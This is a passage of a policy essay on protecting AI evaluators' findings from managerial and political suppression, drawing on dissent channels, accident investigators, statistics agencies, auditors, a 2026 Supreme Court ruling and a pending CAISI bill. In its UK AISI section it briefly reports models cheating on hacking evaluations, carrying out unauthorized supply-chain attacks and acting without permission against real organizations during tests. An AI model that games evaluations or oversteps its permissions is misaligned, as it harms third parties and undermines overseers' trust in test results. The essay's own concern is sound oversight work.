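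Even a strong law usually takes effect only after the damage is done. In 2012 Lawrence Criscione, an engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sent Congress an unclassified report about the danger an upstream dam failure posed to a nuclear plant. Federal law protects such disclosures, yet the commission's inspector general referred him for criminal prosecution. The prosecutor declined the case and Criscione kept his job, but colleagues who saw this might well have decided to stay quiet.

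### A channel for AI evaluators

A written record of the objection is the easiest protection to provide and probably the most useful. Suppose that, in the invented evaluation of 10 simulated attacks, a manager deletes the evaluator's remark that 6 successes was "probably an underestimate". The evaluator could file a short note with the original remark, the evidence for it (three failed runs were still making progress at the time limit) and the manager's reason for the change. A manager who has no reason to give may restore the remark.

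If the manager insists, someone outside the chain of command should decide, based only on whether the published finding still matches the evidence. METR and other private evaluators are so small that most of their staff answer to the same few managers, so they would need to borrow a reviewer from another evaluation organization. That reviewer would have to sign the developer's confidentiality agreement in advance. A government institute could use a standing panel whose members have security clearances and serve fixed terms.

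The panel's ruling should bind the manager. If an organization won't accept that, it could at least require a senior official to approve in writing any departure from the panel's advice, as the Energy Department does.

The timing of a decision matters as much as who makes it. NASA usually puts a disputed decision on hold, but a manager can go ahead by accepting responsibility for the risk. An AI evaluator should not hold up a report for long, because that would let anyone delay a warning by objecting to it. A week would be a reasonable limit, after which the report should appear with both versions of any sentence still in dispute.

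Publishing dissents is the feature of a dissent channel most likely to change a manager's behaviour. A dissent kept on file helps an investigator years later, but customers need to see it when they are deciding whether to use a model. Evaluators should therefore have the right to include a short dissent in the report itself, subject to the same redactions as the rest of the text. If an evaluator prefers to be anonymous, the organization can verify that the dissent's author worked on the test without naming them, although in a team of four everyone will guess who wrote it.

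Protection from retaliation is the hardest part of a dissent channel to provide. A contract or law can forbid dismissal, but an unfriendly manager can leave someone off the next project and cite scheduling. Outside funding and several employers to choose from would probably help an evaluator more than a complaints office. An organization could also publish how many dissents its staff filed each year and whether the people who filed them still worked there a year later, as long as the numbers were large enough to keep individuals anonymous.

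### Dissent as a source of doubt

An AI developer could use a published dissent to cast doubt on the main finding, much as Cooney used the Soon and Baliunas paper. If eleven evaluators conclude that a model is dangerous and one disagrees, the company could announce that experts are divided. Government officials could use the 2025 order's support for dissenting views in the same way.

The NRC's rules reduce this risk. They bar commissioners, and employees in certain confidential or policy-making posts, from filing, so a political appointee can't pose as a dissenting scientist. The NRC also won't reopen an issue it has already considered unless the filer has significant new information. For AI evaluations, only people who worked on the test or reviewed its evidence should be able to file. They should disclose any money or job offers from the developer and identify the exact sentence they dispute.

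When a report includes a dissent, it should give the number of evaluators on each side and print the majority's finding next to the dissent. A developer that quotes the dissent should have to quote the majority's finding too. Some readers will still see only a headline about divided experts. But hiding the disagreement wouldn't prevent that headline, because an unhappy evaluator could leak the objection. Readers of the leak would then see neither the majority's finding nor how many evaluators had disagreed.

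## Whether a government evaluator can be protected from its own government

Although a dissent panel can make a manager restore a deleted sentence, it can't make a minister publish the report. Ministers or a president can usually choose the head of a public testing body, propose its budget and tell it to hold back a release. Some public bodies still regularly publish findings that embarrass their governments, and they rely on quite different protections.

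### Accident investigators, statisticians and auditors

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could criticize the department's safety regulators. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Labor Department, publishes the monthly figures on jobs and unemployment. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) examines how the government spends public money. Its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons.

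| | NTSB | BLS | NAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President, with the Senate's consent; five members, at most three from one party | President, with the Senate's consent, for four years | The monarch, after a Commons vote that needs the prime minister and the chair of the public accounts committee to agree on a name; one ten-year term |
| Removal | President, by statute only for cause | President, at any time | The monarch, but only if both Houses of Parliament ask for it |
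| Budget | Congress, which gets the board's request when the White House does | Congress, as part of the Labor Department's budget | The Commons, advised by a commission of MPs |
| Publication | Board members vote on the findings | The bureau releases figures on dates announced in advance | The auditor general decides |

The NTSB is the closest of the three to an AI evaluator, because it needs technical help from the companies it investigates. Boeing's engineers know more about a Boeing aircraft than the board's staff, so the company joins the fact-finding as a "party". Boeing can check facts and submit proposed findings, but it takes no part in the board's analysis. Board members debate the findings of major investigations in public, and a member who disagrees can publish a dissent.

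The NTSB can also subpoena evidence, so it doesn't depend on companies to invite it back. In June 2024, Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation into a door plug that had blown out of a 737 in flight. The NTSB responded by cutting off Boeing's access to its investigative information, which no AI evaluator is in a position to do to a developer.

The BLS's main protection from political interference is its release calendar. A directive from the White House budget office requires agencies to announce the release dates of major economic statistics in advance. The president's economic advisers see the jobs report shortly before everyone else, when it is already final. An official who wanted to suppress a bad report would have to cancel a release that investors around the world were waiting for.

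The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) has the strongest legal position. By statute, the auditor general has complete discretion over what to examine and how, and a right to see departments' papers. A department checks the facts in a draft but can't stop the report. In March 2024, the NAO put the cost of the government's plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda at £370 million or more, a figure that the Home Office had not fully disclosed. The auditor general may examine how well the government carries out a policy but may not question the policy's merits. The NAO's access also covers only public money, so a similar body for AI would need a new legal right to test private companies' models.

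### The dismissal of the labour statistics commissioner

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the United States had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, that afternoon, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. Revisions are routine because some employers answer the survey late, though these were unusually large. McEntarfer's predecessor William Beach, whom Trump had appointed, called the dismissal groundless and pointed out that commissioners don't see the estimates until the staff have finished them.

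Trump could lawfully fire McEntarfer because the commissioner had never had protection from removal. But the report was already public when he read it, the next one came out on schedule, and the numbers didn't improve that autumn. In September, under an acting commissioner from the career staff, the bureau reported that employers had added only 22,000 jobs in August, and it revised June again, to a loss of 13,000.

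His first choice to replace her, the economist E.J. Antoni, had suggested suspending the monthly report. The White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September, after several senators showed little enthusiasm for it. The figures did have a gap that autumn, but for a different reason: the government shutdown kept the bureau from carrying out its October household survey, so the country has no official unemployment rate for that month. People noticed the gap because they knew when the figure was due.

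An AI testing body could adapt the release calendar used for jobs figures by tying publication to events. If it committed to publishing a finding within, say, 30 days of a model's release, a missing report would be as obvious as a missing unemployment rate. The content of its findings would be harder to protect than the jobs figures. Hundreds of people produce those figures by a published method, so a commissioner who wanted a different number would have to involve many of them. A finding about whether a model is dangerous rests on the judgement of a small team. A new director who preferred "low confidence" to "moderate confidence" might need to persuade only one or two people, and the report would still appear on time.

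### What the Supreme Court changed

Until 2026, the United States usually protected such a body by giving its leaders fixed terms and barring the president from removing them without a good reason. On June 29, the Supreme Court removed most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), by six votes to three. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, because her service didn't fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this restriction was unconstitutional because the president must be free to remove, at will, officials who use the president's power. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent.

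The president can now probably fire the members of dozens of similar agencies without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The NTSB's members may be among them, and Trump had already removed one, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The board's members have a better argument for protection than Slaughter did, because the Supreme Court distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can help Congress to legislate, and accident investigation seems to fit that description. But the board also hears appeals from pilots whose licences the aviation regulator has suspended, and the justices treated deciding such cases as executive power.

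In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the central bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as a narrow one, which held that the administration had not let her argue her case. An AI testing body founded in 2023 couldn't claim a history like the Fed's on either reading.

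Congress still has at least two options. One is to place the evaluator in the legislative branch. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, as long as it doesn't "foist those agencies upon the President". The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, takes this to mean that legislative agencies may fall outside the president's power of removal. The United States already has an equivalent of the NAO, the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves for 15 years and can be removed only by Congress. An AI testing office could be part of the GAO or a separate agency alongside it.

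Placing the evaluator in the legislative branch would limit its power. In 1986 the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so a legislative testing office couldn't block a model's release or fine a developer. An evaluator can do its job without those powers, since that job is to find things out. Getting access to models is a harder problem. In *Slaughter*, the Court described an agency that carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties" as using executive power. An office that could order a developer to hand over an unreleased model might therefore be using executive power, though an office that tested only volunteers' models probably wouldn't be. Congress could avoid this problem by giving a regulator the power to compel access, or by having a committee issue a subpoena on the office's behalf when a developer refused.

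A legislative office would also have to please Congress. Roberts made this point against independent agencies in general, quoting an earlier opinion that they are insulated from the president but "not from politics". A committee chairman who disliked a finding could threaten the office's budget, much as the chairmen who questioned the National Academies' climate review could put pressure on that institution. A White House official can intervene with a phone call, but Congress contains both parties, and hundreds of its members would have to act in public to do the same thing.

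The other option is to protect the report but let the president fire the director. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for how agencies do their work. Congress could therefore require a testing body to publish each finding by a deadline, with exceptions only for listed secrets. If the president fired the director before the deadline, the successor would still have to publish. The law would need to let outsiders sue if the report didn't appear, or the duty might go unenforced, like the fines for unreported clinical trials.

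Some of the other procedures the Congressional Research Service lists would suit an evaluator badly. A quorum rule, like the NTSB's, stops an agency from acting when too few members are in office. That is useful for restraining a regulator, but a president could silence an evaluator by firing enough members and leaving their seats empty. Requiring a supermajority vote would let a minority of members block unfavorable findings.

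### The CAISI bill

On June 18, 2026, about two weeks after the executive order that led to the halt in CAISI's reports, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill to write CAISI into law. Three Republicans and a Democrat joined him (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). A week later, the House science committee approved the bill 29 to 0 (House Science Committee, *Full Committee Markup*).

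The bill does little to protect CAISI's findings. The version that Obernolte took to the committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), has an "Optional publication" clause that lets the director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". CAISI published reports for years without such a clause, and a superior who can tell the director what is appropriate can still block publication. The clause might have some symbolic value, because a White House official who ordered the director not to publish would be taking over a decision that Congress had given to the director.

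A second clause bars the release of information that a company provides to the director without the company's consent, and exempts that information from the Freedom of Information Act. Protecting a developer's documents is reasonable, but the clause doesn't specify whether "information" includes what CAISI learns by testing a model that the company has lent it. A developer could argue that it does, because every result came from the company's model. If a court agreed, each American developer could legally block the publication of findings about its unreleased models.

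The bill's only section on integrity requires CAISI's publications to go through NIST's internal review, as far as the director finds this practicable. That review can catch scientific errors, but the requirement doesn't forbid anyone in the Commerce Department or the White House from changing a conclusion afterwards. The director must also consult the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and several others, and no rule limits them to commenting. The director can raise disagreements by sending assessments straight to the National Security Council, but the bill creates no such route to Congress.

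The Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director. The bill requires relevant experience but sets no fixed term and no limits on removal. Such limits would have been legally doubtful because *Slaughter* left open whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials appointed by a department head. The Secretary may commission a study of where to place CAISI, but the study would compare only options within the Commerce Department.

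The bill authorizes $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, while Congress provided at most $10 million for 2026. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress would have to vote for the money separately each year. Roll Call reported that Obernolte himself called the sum insufficient. He proposed amendments to authorize $100 million and to lift a cap of 15 on specially paid technical experts, but withdrew both. CAISI would also expire five years after the bill became law unless Congress renewed it.

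The committee adopted amendments on AI agents, research into how models reach their outputs, and tracking how far AI can automate AI research. None of the amendments on its record, adopted or withdrawn, concerned publication or political interference, although news of the halt had been public for more than two weeks.

The committee vote is the last action on the bill listed in the American Institute of Physics' tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). If the House and Senate don't pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. They could then change "may" to "shall" in the publication clause, add a deadline, and state that a company's information doesn't include the evaluator's own finding. The bill already requires a yearly report to two committees, and that report could list every finding that someone outside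 CAISI had delayed, changed or stopped.

### The British institute

UK AISI has even less legal protection than the bill would give CAISI. No act of Parliament created it or requires it to publish. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its staff are civil servants who work for ministers. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised in November 2024 to make it a more independent arm's-length body, but it is still inside the department.

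Ministers control which questions the institute studies, and they have used that control. When the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. There is a decent case for that choice, since a small team can't study everything.

A policy paper from February 2024 governs what UK AISI publishes. It commits the institute to releasing a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. The institute also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. These are sensible grounds for redaction, but "a selection" also allows selective publication. A minister could change the policy without asking Parliament. The public can request unpublished results under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, but its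 exemptions for national security, commercial interests and policy-making would cover a good deal of the institute's work.

In practice, the institute has become more open. In May 2024 it reported that basic attacks got past the safeguards of every model it had tested, but it identified the models by colours instead of names, so customers couldn't tell which companies to avoid. By 2026 it was naming them. AISI's website lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. That September, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

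The same list includes partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but no title or summary on it announces an evaluation of a named Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI model. Google's models may be included in the broader comparisons, and a developer may have refused consent. Google DeepMind is also based in London, so it is the leading developer that British ministers have most reason to favour. Nothing suggests that ministers have asked the institute to withhold anything, but a public register of evaluations would show whether any had gone unpublished.

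Publishing bad news about American companies is a fairly weak test of the institute's independence from the British government. It has some value, because the same ministry signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 on using AI in public services and attracting investment. The institute faced a harder test when it had to report on itself.

On August 4, 2026, UK AISI announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted without permission against real people and organizations during the institute's own hacking tests. It published a technical report with the statement and changed its testing rules, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). In October it published an account of its new security measures, in which it acknowledged that work remained, and an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain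 attack.

A ministry that routinely suppressed embarrassing findings would have been tempted to suppress this one, though the finding might not have stayed secret. The affected organizations could have spoken up, and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents of its own a few days earlier. The episode is good evidence of the institute's present habits and of current ministers' tolerance for them, but it doesn't show what a different minister would do. CAISI's record is a reason for caution, because it too published findings on American models before a new administration took over.

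### Several evaluators for one model

If no government can be trusted to always leave its own evaluator alone, evaluators in several countries could test the same model. This already works to some extent. White House officials can't give orders to UK AISI, so it was able to publish its finding on GPT-6 Astra while CAISI was silent.

Having institutes in several countries test the same model could make findings harder to suppress. Suppose three institutes test a model and each has a one in three chance that its government will silence it. If those chances are independent, all three will be silenced in only one case in 27. Governments would also have less reason to silence their institutes, since hiding a finding that two other countries are about to publish mostly makes a government look bad.

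But the chances often aren't independent. If all three institutes get the model under the same contract, which gives the developer a veto, a single refusal stops all three from publishing. The chance of suppression is then one in three again, or however likely the developer is to refuse. Evaluators can reduce this risk by negotiating as a group for the right to publish. Otherwise they are likely to get whatever terms the weakest of them accepted.

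The American government could also interfere with foreign testers indirectly, because most of the leading developers are American. If the Commerce Department extended the licensing it imposed on Anthropic's newest models to cover access before release, it could decide whether UK AISI got to test a model. A developer that wants to stay on good terms with the government might also withhold access without being ordered to.

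An ally's secrecy rules can also restrict what a government evaluator publishes. Intelligence services normally share material on condition that the recipient doesn't release it without permission. If the National Security Agency gave Britain the results of its classified hacking tests, UK AISI would learn from them but might be able to publish less, because any finding that drew on them would need American consent. An institute can stay free to publish its own findings by running its tests and writing up the results before it reads anyone else's secret ones.

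Separate reports are safer than joint ones because either partner can hold up a joint report by refusing to sign. CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 together, which saved work and probably gave the result more weight. Institutes could instead share tasks and data but write their own conclusions. The CAISI bill would allow this, since it lets the director share information with similar bodies abroad, except those in countries such as China and Russia.

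Private evaluators add a different kind of protection because the government doesn't employ them. METR can publish a warning about an American model even if the White House objects, provided its agreement with the developer allows it and none of the evidence is classified.

Evaluators will sometimes disagree, especially if they had different versions of the model or different amounts of time. A developer would naturally quote the mildest report. Assurance levels like those Brundage and colleagues propose would help readers see which evaluator was able to examine the model more thoroughly.

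Redundancy works best after a model's release, when any institute can buy access without being blocked by a contract or export licence. It is weakest in the weeks before release, when a finding could still change the decision to release the model, because the developer may give access to only one or two government institutes. It would help if at least one of them were outside the developer's home country and its right to publish were agreed before testing began.
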